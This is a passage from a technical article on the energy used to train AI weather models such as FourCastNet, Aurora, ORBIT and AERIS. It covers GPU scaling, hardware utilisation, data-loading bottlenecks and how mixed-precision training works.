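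When adding GPUs, a team can keep the global batch (the total number of examples in each update) fixed, so each GPU gets fewer examples. Or it can keep the local batch (the number of examples per GPU) fixed, so the global batch grows with the number of GPUs. The table shows the main phase for the runs with published totals. The last column is again energy divided by GPU-hours.

| GPUs | Local batch | Global batch | Hours | GPU-hours | Energy (kWh) | kW per GPU |
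|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 A100 | 4 | 16 | 140 | 560 | 121 | 0.22 |
| 16 A100 | 1 | 16 | 43 | 693 | 145 | 0.21 |
| 16 A100 | 4 | 64 | 41 | 651 | 136 | 0.21 |
| 32 A100 | 1 | 32 | 28 | 909 | 176 | 0.19 |
| 64 A100 | 1 | 64 | 16 | 1,034 | 195 | 0.19 |
| 4 H100 | 4 | 16 | 105 | 421 | 116 | 0.27 |
| 16 H100 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 516 | 145 | 0.28 |
| 32 H100 | 1 | 32 | 21 | 663 | 174 | 0.26 |

Huber and colleagues ran most of these set-ups only once because of the cost. They repeated one shortened run on 64 GPUs three times and measured 52 ± 2 kWh. Differences of a few percent between rows could therefore be noise, but the rise from 121 to 195 kWh is far too large to be explained that way.

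With the global batch fixed at 64, going from 16 to 64 A100s cut training time by 61% and raised energy use by 43%, while forecast accuracy stayed about the same. With the local batch fixed at one example, the same change in GPU count raised energy use by 35%, but forecasts became less accurate. The error in the height of the 500-hectopascal surface rose slightly once the global batch exceeded 4 examples and more steeply above 64. Larger batches mean fewer updates from the same data, which leaves the model less well trained.

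FourCastNet reaches this limit very early. When Huber and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ResNet50, a standard image classifier, its accuracy held up to a batch size of 8,192. A team training a network like FourCastNet can't use hundreds of GPUs in this way without losing accuracy, however much energy it uses. In the two-step phase, energy use was higher and grew even faster with the number of GPUs.

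### When more processors use more energy

Adding GPUs raises total energy whenever GPU-hours grow faster than average power per GPU falls. If the work had divided perfectly, 16 A100s would have finished in 35 hours, a quarter of the time 4 took. They took 43 hours, so GPU-hours rose by 24%. Average power per GPU fell by only 3%, so energy rose by 20%.

GPU-hours grow because the GPUs must average their corrections after every update, and none can continue until all have finished. With a fixed global batch, each GPU does less arithmetic between these exchanges, so the exchanges take up a larger share of the time. With a fixed local batch, each GPU does the same amount of arithmetic between exchanges, but more GPUs take part in each exchange and more read from the same storage.

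Splitting each copy of the model across several GPUs can reduce the efficiency lost at scale. On 256 A100s, with the work per GPU held constant, WeatherMixer kept 51% of its small-scale speed per GPU when each GPU had its own copy, 68% with two GPUs per copy, and 72% with four. At 51%, each unit of work takes almost twice as many GPU-hours as at small scale, while at 72% it takes 39% more. More recently, *Training Multi-Billion-Parameter AI Weather Models with Optimized Domain and Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports that Jigsaw runs 6.4 times as fast on eight GPUs as on one. That is a good speedup, but the same training still takes 25% more GPU-hours.

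Adding GPUs sometimes saves energy. When Huber and colleagues trained ResNet50 on one GPU, the server's two CPUs stayed on for the whole run and used 18.9 kWh, more than the GPU itself. With all four of the server's GPUs working, the run finished much sooner and the CPUs used only 6.7 kWh. Total energy was lowest with four GPUs for both ResNet50 and FourCastNet. Spreading the training across more servers shortened it further but used more energy.

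Training on more GPUs can still be worth the extra energy. FourCastNet's main training phase took nearly six days on 4 A100s and 16 hours on 64, but the faster run used 74 kWh more. That adds about 30 kg of CO2e at the carbon intensity and PUE that Kieckhefen and colleagues used. The extra energy matters more for a model that takes tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours to train, or for a team that trains dozens of versions.

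### What GPU-hours hide

The H100 trained FourCastNet in about 25% fewer GPU-hours than the A100, but measured energy hardly changed because each H100 drew more power. The H100 runs used between 4% less and 0.3% more energy than the matching A100 runs. Even the 4% difference is too small to be meaningful, because Yang and colleagues found 5% sensor errors that vary at random from one GPU to another. The sensors are reliable for comparing two programs on the same GPU. The H100 figures also leave out memory, which those servers couldn't measure. Newer chips may well save energy on other networks, but they don't always do so.

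Colfescu and colleagues estimated the training energy of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather by multiplying GPU-hours by 70% of the chip's rated power. These runs also provide a check on that formula.

| Run | Formula (kWh) | Sensors (kWh) | Sensors ÷ formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherMixer, 8 A100s, one per copy | 386 | 579 | 1.50 |
| FourCastNet, 4 A100s | 157 | 121 | 0.77 |
| FourCastNet, 64 A100s | 290 | 195 | 0.67 |
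| FourCastNet, 4 H100s | 206 | 116 | 0.56 |

The formula's estimate was a third too low for WeatherMixer but well above the readings for FourCastNet, even though those readings include the CPUs, and on the A100s the memory as well, while the formula counts only the GPUs. So the formula isn't a safe lower bound for a network that leaves its GPUs partly idle. FourCastNet's A100s drew less than the 60 to 80% of rated power that *Position* (2026), a paper on the footprint of open-source AI, gives as typical for GPUs.

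Part of the gap between the two models comes from what was measured. WeatherMixer's figures come from sensors for the whole server, including the network cards, while FourCastNet's add up separate component readings. But WeatherMixer averaged about 1.7 kW per four-GPU server, and FourCastNet only 0.7 to 1.0 kW on the same kind of machine. Network cards are unlikely to account for that difference, and WeatherMixer's dense matrix multiplications probably kept the GPUs much busier. Measuring one run both ways would show how much each factor contributes.

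The power readings over time support this explanation. During FourCastNet training, the A100s' power swung widely and kept dropping back to a baseline, as happens when a GPU runs out of work. The H100s' power was steadier and didn't drop back. Huber and colleagues suspect that data loading plays a large part in the difference. They also warn that repeated heating and cooling from such swings can shorten a GPU's life. That would raise the embodied carbon per hour of use, which energy totals don't include.

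Power readings alone can't show whether a GPU is waiting for data or for other GPUs. Built-in GPU sensors usually return averages at a low rate (*PowerSensor3*, 2025), and a single training update can finish within a second or two. Engineers therefore combine power readings with a profiler, software that logs what each GPU is doing. *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (Kieckhefen, Gutiérrez Hermosillo Muriedas and colleagues, 2026) reports such measurements for BEAST, a weather model that uses the Jigsaw software. In a run on 16 GPUs of the JUPITER supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, the GPUs spent about 72% of the time computing, 25% waiting for communication and 1% idle. Each drew 514 watts on average. Communication probably accounted for less than a quarter of the GPUs' energy, because GPUs usually draw less power while waiting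 than while computing.

BEAST's final training run was far larger than that test, lasting about 279 hours on 1,536 GPUs, or some 428,000 GPU-hours. At 514 watts each, the GPUs would have used about 220,000 kWh, three and a half times the estimate for Pangu-Weather. The difference is mainly because BEAST learns a range of values for each parameter instead of a single value, and every update runs each example through the network with 96 different random draws from those ranges. The BEAST estimate combines published hours with power measured on a larger version of the model, so the true figure could differ noticeably. It also leaves out the CPUs and cooling.

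## ORBIT, AERIS and five models on one processor: designing model and hardware together

A GPU still draws power while it waits for data or for other GPUs. Developers can reduce that waste through hardware-algorithm co-design, which means choosing the network, number format, data layout and division of work to suit the machine. *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware–Software Co-Design* (Makin and Maliakkal, 2025) uses the term for work on both hardware and software, including the design of new chips. Weather modellers can rarely commission a chip, so they usually fit the model to an existing machine.

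Three quantities determine the energy that the processors use:

**energy = operations needed × average power ÷ operations per second**

Co-design can reduce the number of operations or increase the rate at which the processor performs them. Papers on weather models usually report the rate, often as utilisation (the share of the processor's theoretical peak), but seldom report how much power the processor draws.

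### Five models on the same GPU

For *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Aurora, AIFS, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Nvidia's SFNO on H100s with the same quarter-degree ERA5 data. SFNO does much of its computation on wave patterns over the sphere instead of on grid points. The study took more than 430,000 GPU-hours because the team trained each model at many sizes. At 70% of an H100's rated power, that comes to about 210,000 kWh, more than three times the estimate for Pangu-Weather's original training.

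The table gives the rates they achieved, in trillions of operations per second. The last column is a recalculation explained below.

| Model | Achieved rate | Utilisation as published | Utilisation with the peak halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 368 | 37.2% | 74% |
| AIFS | 33.7 | 1.70% | 3.4% |
| GraphCast | 10.15 | 1.03% | 2.1% |
| Pangu-Weather | 3.25 | 0.33% | 0.66% |
| SFNO | 0.215 | 0.022% | 0.043% |

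The published percentages use a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second for AIFS, which ran in 16 bits, and 989 trillion for the other four models, which ran in 32 bits. According to a footnote in Nvidia's H100 datasheet, both peaks apply "with sparsity" and are half as high without it. With sparsity, the chip skips half of the multiplications because half of the parameters are zero, in a fixed pattern. Ordinary training has no such pattern, so the percentages should use the "dense" peaks, about 990 trillion in 16 bits and 495 trillion in 32, and this doubles every percentage.

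Aurora's corrected figure of 74% looks too high. It would be exceptional for a complete training run, and even Jigsaw's large matrix multiplications reached only 43% of the TF32 peak on an A100. Much of Aurora's arithmetic may have been in 16 bits. The dense 16-bit peak is the same 989 trillion operations per second that Yu and colleagues used, so their 37.2% would then be right. Alternatively, their count of operations may be too high. They calculated it from formulas for each network instead of reading it from the chip, and any overcount inflates the rate by the same factor.

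The utilisation figures for the other 32-bit models are also uncertain, because the H100's peak of 495 trillion operations a second applies only to TF32. In ordinary fp32 its peak is 67 trillion. Aurora ran far faster than that, so it can't have used ordinary fp32 throughout, but GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and SFNO could have. If they did, GraphCast's utilisation was about 15% and Pangu-Weather's about 5%. A utilisation figure therefore means little unless the developers also state the format and the peak. Achieved rates are safer to compare because they don't depend on the assumed peak, and Aurora's is 36 times GraphCast's.

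### Why message passing has to wait for memory

An H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its main memory. To reach its dense TF32 peak, it must do about 590 operations for every 32-bit number it reads. If a network does fewer, the arithmetic units sit idle for part of the time.

GraphCast stores the state of the atmosphere at the points of a mesh and passes messages along the links between them. In each round, the GPU fetches the values at both ends of every link, computes a message from them, and then adds up the messages that arrive at each point. Because each four-byte number is used in only one addition, memory bandwidth limits this step to at most 0.84 trillion operations a second, or 0.17% of the dense peak. The values are also scattered in memory, which slows reading further. GraphCast's overall rate is higher because computing the messages involves matrix multiplications,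 which reuse their inputs many times.

Attention, the central operation of a transformer such as Aurora, compares every point in a group with every other point. In a group of 900 points, the GPU uses each point's numbers in 900 comparisons, and it can keep blocks of those numbers in small, fast memory on the chip. The comparisons amount to one large matrix multiplication, the operation GPU makers have optimised most.

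AIFS also uses attention, yet it reached only 3.4% of its dense peak. Yu and colleagues calculate that most of its arithmetic is in the decoder, which sends information along links from a small internal grid to 542,080 output points. This is still message passing, even though attention weights the messages. How a network accesses its data seems to matter more here than whether it is a transformer.

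### What happened when the data came for free

SFNO and Pangu-Weather were slow mainly because they were waiting for training data to load from storage. When Yu and colleagues removed that wait by using synthetic data instead of real weather maps, SFNO's rate rose from 0.215 to 9.56 trillion operations a second and Pangu-Weather's from 3.25 to 33.5 trillion. If each example required the same amount of arithmetic as before, waiting had taken up about 98% of SFNO's running time and 90% of Pangu-Weather's. With synthetic data, SFNO's rate almost matches GraphCast's, and Pangu-Weather's almost matches AIFS's.

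Running on synthetic data can reveal a bottleneck but not remove it, because the network learns nothing from such data. It does show that the bottom two rows of the table mostly reflect the software that loads the data, which a team can rewrite without changing the network.

Aurora used the same data loader as Pangu-Weather and still reached 368 trillion operations a second. It probably does so much more arithmetic on each example that loading keeps up, as it did for WeatherMixer in fp32. A developer could raise any network's utilisation by giving it more arithmetic to do per example, but that would use more energy unless the extra arithmetic also let the network learn from fewer examples.

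### Utilisation and skill per kilowatt-hour

GraphCast made the worst use of its GPU of any model that wasn't held up by data loading, but it had the lowest forecast error for a given number of parameters. After 30 terabytes of training data, counting repeats, it had the lowest error of the five models, but by 100 terabytes Aurora's was lower. Ten times as much data cut Aurora's error by a factor of 3.2 and GraphCast's by a factor of 2.3, so the ranking depends on how long the models are trained.

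None of these comparisons is per kilowatt-hour. If their processors drew equal power, GraphCast would use 36 times as much energy per operation as Aurora, so it would use less energy to reach a given error only if it needed less than a thirty-sixth of the operations. In practice the gap is smaller, because an underused GPU draws less power. The H100s that trained FourCastNet averaged 0.27 kW each, including the CPUs' share, while a busy H100 can draw 0.7 kW on its own. If GraphCast's processors drew 0.27 kW each and Aurora's drew 0.7 kW, GraphCast would use 14 times as much energy per operation.

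The reconstructed energy use of the original training runs is similar, at about 2,900 kWh for GraphCast and 3,800 kWh for Aurora's pretraining. The two models ran on different chips and learned from different data, but a 36-fold gap in utilisation needn't produce a similar gap in energy.

Yu and colleagues also found that, among networks with about the same number of parameters, wide ones with few layers had lower errors than narrow, deep ones. The wide networks might also run faster, because wide layers mean larger matrix multiplications, which suit a GPU. For a GraphCast with 1.6 million parameters, the researchers' formula implies one round of message passing at a width of 256, compared with about 11 rounds at a width of 128.

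The energy saving is uncertain. Doubling the width quadruples most of the computation in the layers that cover the full grid of a million points, so the wide network may need more operations in total, even with fewer rounds. The tests also covered only six-hour forecasts.

### ORBIT: keeping the busiest traffic inside a server

The main difficulty with very large models is that one copy of the network doesn't fit in a single server. In *ORBIT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained weather and climate transformers with up to 113 billion parameters on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Each Frontier server has four AMD MI250X cards, each of which works as two GPUs.

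Most of a transformer's work consists of multiplying an input *x* by one matrix, A, and then by another, B. ORBIT cuts A into blocks of columns and B into matching blocks of rows:

xAB = xA₁B₁ + xA₂B₂ + … 

Each group of GPUs computes one term, and the groups add up their results. Within a group, the GPUs work on different examples and divide the storage of the group's blocks. No GPU has to assemble the whole model. On 512 GPUs, the common method that does assemble it ran out of memory above 20 billion parameters, and standard tensor parallelism did so above 73 billion. ORBIT's combination of the two reached 143 billion.

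Speed depended heavily on how the groups were arranged on the machine. GPUs that share the work on one example have to exchange results in every layer, while those working on different examples communicate less often. The fastest arrangement split each example's work among 8 GPUs, the number in one server, so the most frequent exchanges stayed within that server. With the same 113-billion-parameter model and the same 512 GPUs, it was 25 times as fast as an arrangement that split the work among 256 GPUs. This is unusually clean evidence for co-design, although Wang, Liu and colleagues timed the two arrangements and didn't measure their power.

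ORBIT does most of its arithmetic in bf16 and rescales gradients that would otherwise be too large or too small for the format. On 512 GPUs, this cut the time per example from 0.97 to 0.49 seconds. Fetching parameters before the GPU needed them cut it to 0.40 seconds. Finally, recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, as AIFS also does, cut it to 0.17 seconds. Recomputing adds arithmetic, so the gain presumably came from using the freed memory for larger batches.

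On 49,152 GPUs, the 113-billion-parameter model sustained 684 petaFLOPS, or 684 million billion operations a second. A 10-billion-parameter version reached 1.6 exaFLOPS. AMD's 16-bit peak for the card is 383 trillion operations a second, so these rates are about 7% and 17% of the machine's theoretical peak. Across all model sizes, ORBIT's speed per GPU at full scale was 41% to 85% of its speed per GPU on 512 GPUs. The same training would therefore take 18% to 144% more GPU-hours at full scale than on 512 GPUs.

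### AERIS: dividing the map into windows

*AERIS* (Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues, 2025) reached a much higher rate with diffusion models of 1.3 to 80 billion parameters. The team used Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory that is unrelated to Microsoft's weather model of the same name. Each of its servers has six Intel GPUs, each made up of two processors called tiles.

AERIS treats every point of a quarter-degree grid as a separate item, which makes about a million items per weather map. Comparing each with all the others would be far too expensive. The network instead compares points only within square windows, 30 by 30 points for six-hour steps, and shifts the windows between layers so that information can spread around the globe. Because the windows are independent within a layer, different servers can process different windows without talking to each other. The team combined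 this with three other ways of dividing the work:

- The 12 tiles in a server share the points of each window, so the heaviest exchanges use the fast links inside the server.
- Groups of servers handle successive layers and pass results along like an assembly line.
- Several complete copies of the model process different examples.

The 40-billion-parameter model split its windows across 36 servers and its layers across 20 such groups, so one copy took up 720 servers. Fourteen copies used 10,080 servers, which contain 120,960 tiles.

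The division by windows also eases bottlenecks in data loading and memory. Each server reads only its own part of the map from storage, much as in Jigsaw. Each tile stores fewer intermediate results, so it may not need to recompute them, which could save energy as well as time.

The matrix multiplications run in bf16, while the stored parameters and gradients stay in fp32. Lowering their precision too did not make training significantly faster. The 40-billion-parameter model sustained 10.21 exaFLOPS over the whole training loop, including data loading, or 38.4% of the machine's peak. The 1.3-billion-parameter model reached only 21.6% because it has less arithmetic to do between data exchanges.

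Dividing the work more finely reduces efficiency here as well. When the team spread the same batch of 140 examples over four times as many servers, training became only 2.4 times as fast, so each example took about 67% more server-hours.

### ORBIT-2: doing less arithmetic in the first place

Unlike ORBIT, its successor *ORBIT-2* (Wang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is built for downscaling, which means turning a coarse weather map into a detailed one. Earlier networks first enlarge the coarse map and then apply attention to all the extra points. ORBIT-2 applies attention to the coarse map and leaves the enlarging to a small side branch that takes little compute.

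On 128 GPUs, this made training 660 times as fast as with a standard transformer, and the maps were slightly more accurate. The comparison used the smallest model, with 9.5 million parameters, and the coarsest task, from 622 to 156 kilometres. On a finer grid the standard transformer ran out of memory, so there is no speed-up figure for the resolutions that matter most to users.

Two further changes gave smaller gains on the finer grid. Merging points in areas with little detail made training up to 7.1 times as fast. Cutting the map into 16 tiles, so that the network compares only nearby points, gave a 1.9-fold speedup. With 36 tiles the speedup fell to 1.6-fold, because neighbouring tiles must overlap and the overlaps make up more of the work.

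These savings come mostly from doing fewer operations, so utilisation doesn't measure them. A network that skips unnecessary arithmetic may even have lower utilisation than the one it replaces. Doing fewer operations is more valuable for saving energy than raising utilisation, because a processor that finishes in a fraction of the time can hardly draw enough extra power to cancel the saving.

ORBIT-2 also uses bf16 and ran on up to 32,768 of Frontier's GPUs. Its largest model, with 10 billion parameters, sustained 1.8 exaFLOPS, about 29% of the peak. This slightly exceeds ORBIT's best rate, on two-thirds as many GPUs.

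### Scaling tests and full training runs

None of the three papers reports energy or power. Their record rates come from scaling tests, which measure how fast training runs on a given number of processors and can end before the model performs well. The models with detailed published forecast or downscaling scores are much smaller than those that set the records.

| Model | Highest sustained rate (exaFLOPS) | Size of that model | Largest model with detailed scores |
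|---|---|---|---|
| ORBIT | 1.6 | 10 billion | 115 million |
| ORBIT-2 | 1.8 | 10 billion | 126 million |
| AERIS | 10.2 | 40 billion | 1.3 billion |

Training energy can be estimated for some of these models. AMD rates the MI250X card at 500 watts, and Intel rates Aurora's GPU at 600 watts. With the same factor of 0.7 as before, and counting only the GPUs, that gives 1.4 kW per Frontier server and 2.5 kW per Aurora server.

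Wang, Liu and colleagues trained every size of ORBIT for two and a half passes through 1.2 million examples. One pass with the largest model takes 0.8 hours on 49,152 GPUs, so at that speed the whole run would take two hours and use about 17,000 kWh.

The AERIS training recipe uses 3 million examples, and the 40-billion-parameter model processes 50 a second on the full machine. Hatanpää and colleagues project that training would take about 15 hours, though these figures give nearly 17. Either way, the run would use roughly 400,000 kWh. They also found the 1.3-billion-parameter model 18 times as fast as the larger one on 1,440 servers, processing about 130 examples a second. At that rate, training it on those servers would take 6.5 hours and use about 24,000 kWh.

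| Training | Server-hours | Energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| ORBIT, 113 billion parameters | 12,300 | 17,000 |
| AERIS, 1.3 billion | 9,300 | 24,000 |
| AERIS, 40 billion (projected) | 150,000 to 170,000 | 380,000 to 420,000 |
| AERIS, 13 billion, trained to convergence (projected) | 1.5 million | 3.8 million |

ORBIT has by far the most parameters, but its run used the least energy because its maps have 32,768 points, while AERIS's have more than a million.

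The last row shows that a scaling test can be a misleading guide to the energy needed for training. Hatanpää and colleagues expect a 13-billion-parameter model to need about 1.5 million server-hours before it stops improving. That is about ten times their projection for a model three times the size, so 3 million examples are evidently too few for models this large. At 3.8 million kWh, the run would use about 60 times the estimate for Pangu-Weather and a quarter of the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B.

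Only the 1.3-billion-parameter AERIS has demonstrated forecast skill. Its forecasts beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on several measures and are competitive with GenCast's, but by these estimates its training took between 12 and 46 times as much energy as GenCast's. AERIS stays stable for 90 days, whereas the quarter-degree GenCast breaks down after about two weeks. On this evidence, the extra energy is hard to justify for ordinary ten-day forecasts.

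One argument for large models in ORBIT is that they adapt to a new task with fewer examples. For 30-day forecasts, the 115-million-parameter version needed about 76,000 ERA5 examples to reach the same score that the 10-billion-parameter version reached with 32,800. The larger model therefore needed 57% fewer examples but roughly 37 times as much arithmetic, because it has 87 times as many parameters and uses all of them to process each example.

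### AI4Land: ninety files per example

The largest gain from co-design in a full training run may come from a much more modest change. Mozaffari, Castaño and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Deep Learning Framework for Global High-Resolution Land Use Reconstruction*, describe AI4Land, a network that turns coarse land-use data into maps with one-kilometre detail for climate models. They trained it on 4 to 32 H100 GPUs of MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer in Barcelona.

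When the team gave each server the same amount of work and went from one server to eight, the system kept 97.7% of its ideal speed. This doesn't show that the training was efficient, because the test compares the system only with its own speed on one server. If the GPUs spend most of their time waiting for files on one server, they can wait just as long on eight and the system will still score close to 100%.

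Dainelli and colleagues describe a 2026 master's thesis in which F. Mirabent Rubinat found that the AI4Land training software left GPUs idle for most of each step while they waited for files. Loading a single example meant opening around ninety files, because the original layout scattered its roughly 35 layers of information, including land-use fractions, soil, terrain and an earlier land-use map, over many small files. Mirabent Rubinat merged the data into fewer, larger files, which reduced the number opened per example to nine.

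The projected time for a full training run fell from 54 hours to 1.3 hours, and efficiency on eight parallel processes rose from 69% to 86%. The original 69% is well below the 97.7% in the AI4Land paper, so the two tests probably used different software versions or setups.

The projected run is 41 times shorter, which is more than a tenfold cut in file openings can explain by itself. Larger files are also faster to read, and the projection may include other improvements. A complete run could still have delays that a short test misses. The data are identical bit for bit, so the network should learn exactly what it would have learned before, whereas most other ways of saving energy carry some risk to accuracy.

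The energy saving would be somewhat smaller than the time saving. Suppose each H100 drew 0.27 kW while it was mostly waiting, like the GPUs that trained FourCastNet, and 0.97 kW afterwards, the highest average in the server measurements by Newkirk and colleagues. The new file layout would then cut energy per GPU from 14.6 to 1.3 kWh, or by about 90%, even though power draw would more than triple.

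## FourCastNet and Aurora: how mixed-precision training works

ORBIT, AERIS and AIFS were all trained in mixed precision. *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017), a joint paper by Baidu and Nvidia usually cited under Paulius Micikevicius's name, set out the basic method. The researchers trained networks for image recognition, speech recognition and translation mostly in fp16, and matched the accuracy of fp32 training without changing any other settings.

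### One training step

The software keeps a master copy of every parameter in fp32. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Round the master copy to get a 16-bit copy of the parameters.
2. Run the forward pass with the 16-bit copy, storing the intermediate results in 16 bits.
3. Multiply the training error, or loss, by a large constant.
4. Run the backward pass in 16 bits to get the gradients, which measure each parameter's effect on the loss.
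5. Convert the gradients to fp32 and divide them by the same constant.
6. Use them to update the fp32 master copy.

Long sums also need fp32. Above 2,048, neighbouring fp16 numbers are 2 apart, so adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048 again, and a program that adds up 4,096 ones one at a time gets 2,048. A matrix multiplication consists of many such sums. Nvidia's tensor cores, the parts of the chip that do matrix multiplication, can take 16-bit inputs but add up the products in fp32, and the software rounds only the final result. Narang and colleagues found that some networks lost accuracy without fp32 addition. They also used fp32 for the sums in normalisation layers, which didn't slow training because those layers spend most of their time reading and writing memory.

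### Why the master copy stays in fp32

Suppose a parameter starts at 0.5 and every training step should raise it by 0.0001. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring fp16 numbers are about 0.0005 apart. If the software stores the parameter only in fp16, it rounds 0.5001 back to 0.5 at every step, and the parameter never changes. In fp32 the spacing is about 0.00000006, so the fp32 master copy records each update, and the 16-bit copy changes once enough updates have built up.

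| Steps | fp16 only, no master copy | fp32 master copy | fp16 copy of the master | bf16 copy of the master |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5001 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5003 | 0.5005 | 0.5000 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.5020 | 0.5020 | 0.5039 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.6000 | 0.6001 | 0.6016 |

The parameter in this example is 5,000 times the size of the update. According to Narang and colleagues, fp16 can lose an update once this ratio reaches about 2,048. When they trained a Mandarin speech recogniser without a master copy, it lost 80% of its accuracy relative to the fp32 version, but it matched fp32 when they kept one.

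The master copy matters more with bf16, which has coarser spacing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that short fine-tuning runs with large updates often work in bf16 alone, while long runs with small updates need fp32. Training runs for weather models usually fall into the second group. AIFS's first training phase had 260,000 updates, and Aurora's developers reduced the size of the updates tenfold by the end of pretraining.

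### Loss scaling

The smallest positive number in fp16 is about 0.00000006, and anything below half of that rounds to zero, including a gradient of 0.00000002. If the software first multiplies the loss by 1,024, the same gradient becomes about 0.00002, which fp16 can store to within 0.2%. Dividing by 1,024 in fp32 then recovers the original value. Multiplying the loss once scales every gradient in the network by the same factor, because the backward pass is a chain of multiplications that starts from the loss.

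Many of the networks that Narang and colleagues trained didn't need loss scaling, but some couldn't train properly without it. An object detector failed to train in fp16 without scaling, but with a factor of 8 it scored 77.1%, compared with 76.9% in fp32. A language model trained normally for 300,000 steps before failing, which a factor of 128 prevented. A short test wouldn't have caught that failure, and failing so late can waste most of a run's energy.

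If the factor is too large, gradients exceed 65,504, the largest finite number in fp16, and become infinite. Software therefore usually adjusts the factor during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a procedure in which the factor might start at 32,768. When an infinite or undefined gradient appears, the software skips the update and lowers the factor. After enough consecutive steps without one, it raises the factor again. Each skipped update wastes the energy of a forward and a backward pass, so frequent skips would reduce the savings.

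Bf16's wider range usually lets developers leave out loss scaling, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains. Bf16 can represent the gradient of 0.00000002 without scaling, with a rounding error of at most 0.4%. However, ORBIT's developers used bf16 and still rescaled their gradients.

### Cheaper arithmetic and fewer bytes

Shorter numbers need smaller multiplying circuits, which use less energy. Luo, Fan and colleagues measured this on an H800, a close relative of the H100, in *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025). They ran the same matrix instruction billions of times on random numbers already stored on the chip. The last column shows their results converted to picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation.

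| Format | Trillion operations per joule | Picojoules per operation |
|---|---|---|
| TF32 | 0.92 | 1.09 |
| fp16 | 1.67 | 0.60 |
| fp8 (8-bit) | 3.43 | 0.29 |

Switching from TF32 to fp16 cut the energy per operation by 45%. In a similar test on the A100, the chip used to train both FourCastNet and Aurora, the cut was 56%. These figures include the power drawn by the whole GPU, but the tests do almost nothing except multiply matrices, so the savings are close to a best case for the arithmetic.

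The gap between 16-bit arithmetic and ordinary fp32 is wider still. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) tested a method that imitates each fp32 multiplication with nine bf16 ones. On Nvidia's newer GB200 chip, the method drew more power than ordinary fp32 but finished in less than half the time, and for large matrices it did about 40% more work per joule.

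Moving data may take more energy than Colfescu and colleagues' figure of ten to a hundred times that of an operation. Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, use figures for the H100 of 0.52 picojoules per 16-bit operation and 11.68 per bit read from the GPU's main memory. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes 187 picojoules, as much as about 360 operations, and fetching a 32-bit number takes 374. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives lower figures for both, but the ratio is similar, at about 530. Halving the size of each number halves the energy needed to fetch it, which is the largest use of energy unless the network reuses each number hundreds of times after fetching it.

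Energy estimates based only on operations and bytes can be far too low, because a GPU draws power even when it does little work. *FCDC* (2026), a paper on chip design, compared such estimates with measurements on an Nvidia A40 and found the measured energy was 20 to 1,800 times as high. These were small inference jobs, and the gap should be much narrower for a busy GPU in a training run. Even so, part of the saving from mixed precision comes from finishing sooner, because the GPU draws its baseline power for less time.

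### FourCastNet: fast multiplication, slow everything else

Kurth, Subramanian and colleagues (2022) trained FourCastNet on up to 3,808 A100 GPUs. The network divides the weather map into 64,800 patches and represents each with 1,024 numbers. In every layer, a Fourier transform mixes information between patches. Two large matrix multiplications then process each patch separately, the first expanding it to 4,096 numbers and the second reducing it back to 1,024.

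The large matrix multiplications run in fp16, while the Fourier transforms use fp32 and TF32. A Fourier transform can overflow fp16 because its first output, before any rescaling, is the sum of all the inputs. If 64,800 inputs average 1.02, their sum is 66,096, which is too large for fp16.

Tensor cores did more than 99% of the arithmetic in a training step. The division of time was very different:

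| Operation | Share of step time on one GPU |
|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 37% |
| Elementwise operations | 42% |
| Fourier transforms | 9% |
| Other | 12% |

Elementwise operations treat each number separately, such as adding two maps together or setting negative values to zero. They involve little arithmetic but move a lot of data. For comparison, the multiplication that widens each patch to 4,096 numbers takes 544 billion operations. Based on the H100 energy figures used by Vartziotis and colleagues, those operations use 0.28 joules, and reading and writing the data in 16 bits uses another 0.06 joules. The network then applies a simple function to each of the 265 million results. This adds almost no arithmetic, but reading the numbers and writing them back uses 0.10 joules in 16 bits and 0.20 joules in fp32. Software can avoid some of this reading and writing by merging the function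 with the multiplication.

For a network like FourCastNet, much of the benefit of mixed precision depends on storing intermediate results in 16 bits as well as multiplying in 16 bits.

Kurth and colleagues reached 51% of the A100's fp16 peak on a single GPU, but utilisation fell to 11.9% on 3,808 GPUs. Communication explains much of the drop. When the team split one copy of the model across eight GPUs, communication took up 51% of each step, and faster arithmetic doesn't shorten that time.

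On 3,072 GPUs, the main training phase took 67 minutes, compared with an estimated 40 hours for a basic set-up with small batches. If the A100s ran at 70% of their rated power, they would use about 970 kWh in that time. Kurth and colleagues don't compare this run with an fp32 run, so we can't tell from their results how much of the speed came from the number format.

### Aurora: less memory, fewer GPUs

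Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues pretrained Microsoft's Aurora in bf16 mixed precision (*A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, 2024). Each A100 GPU could still process only one example at a time. To fit the model in memory, the team also recomputed intermediate results during the backward pass and divided the gradients among the GPUs.

Mixed precision doesn't shrink everything that training keeps in memory. Aurora has 1.3 billion parameters, so the fp32 master copy takes 5.2 gigabytes. AdamW, which updates the parameters, keeps two running averages for each one, and these take another 10.4 gigabytes if they are also in fp32. A full bf16 copy of the parameters adds 2.6 gigabytes that fp32 training wouldn't need.

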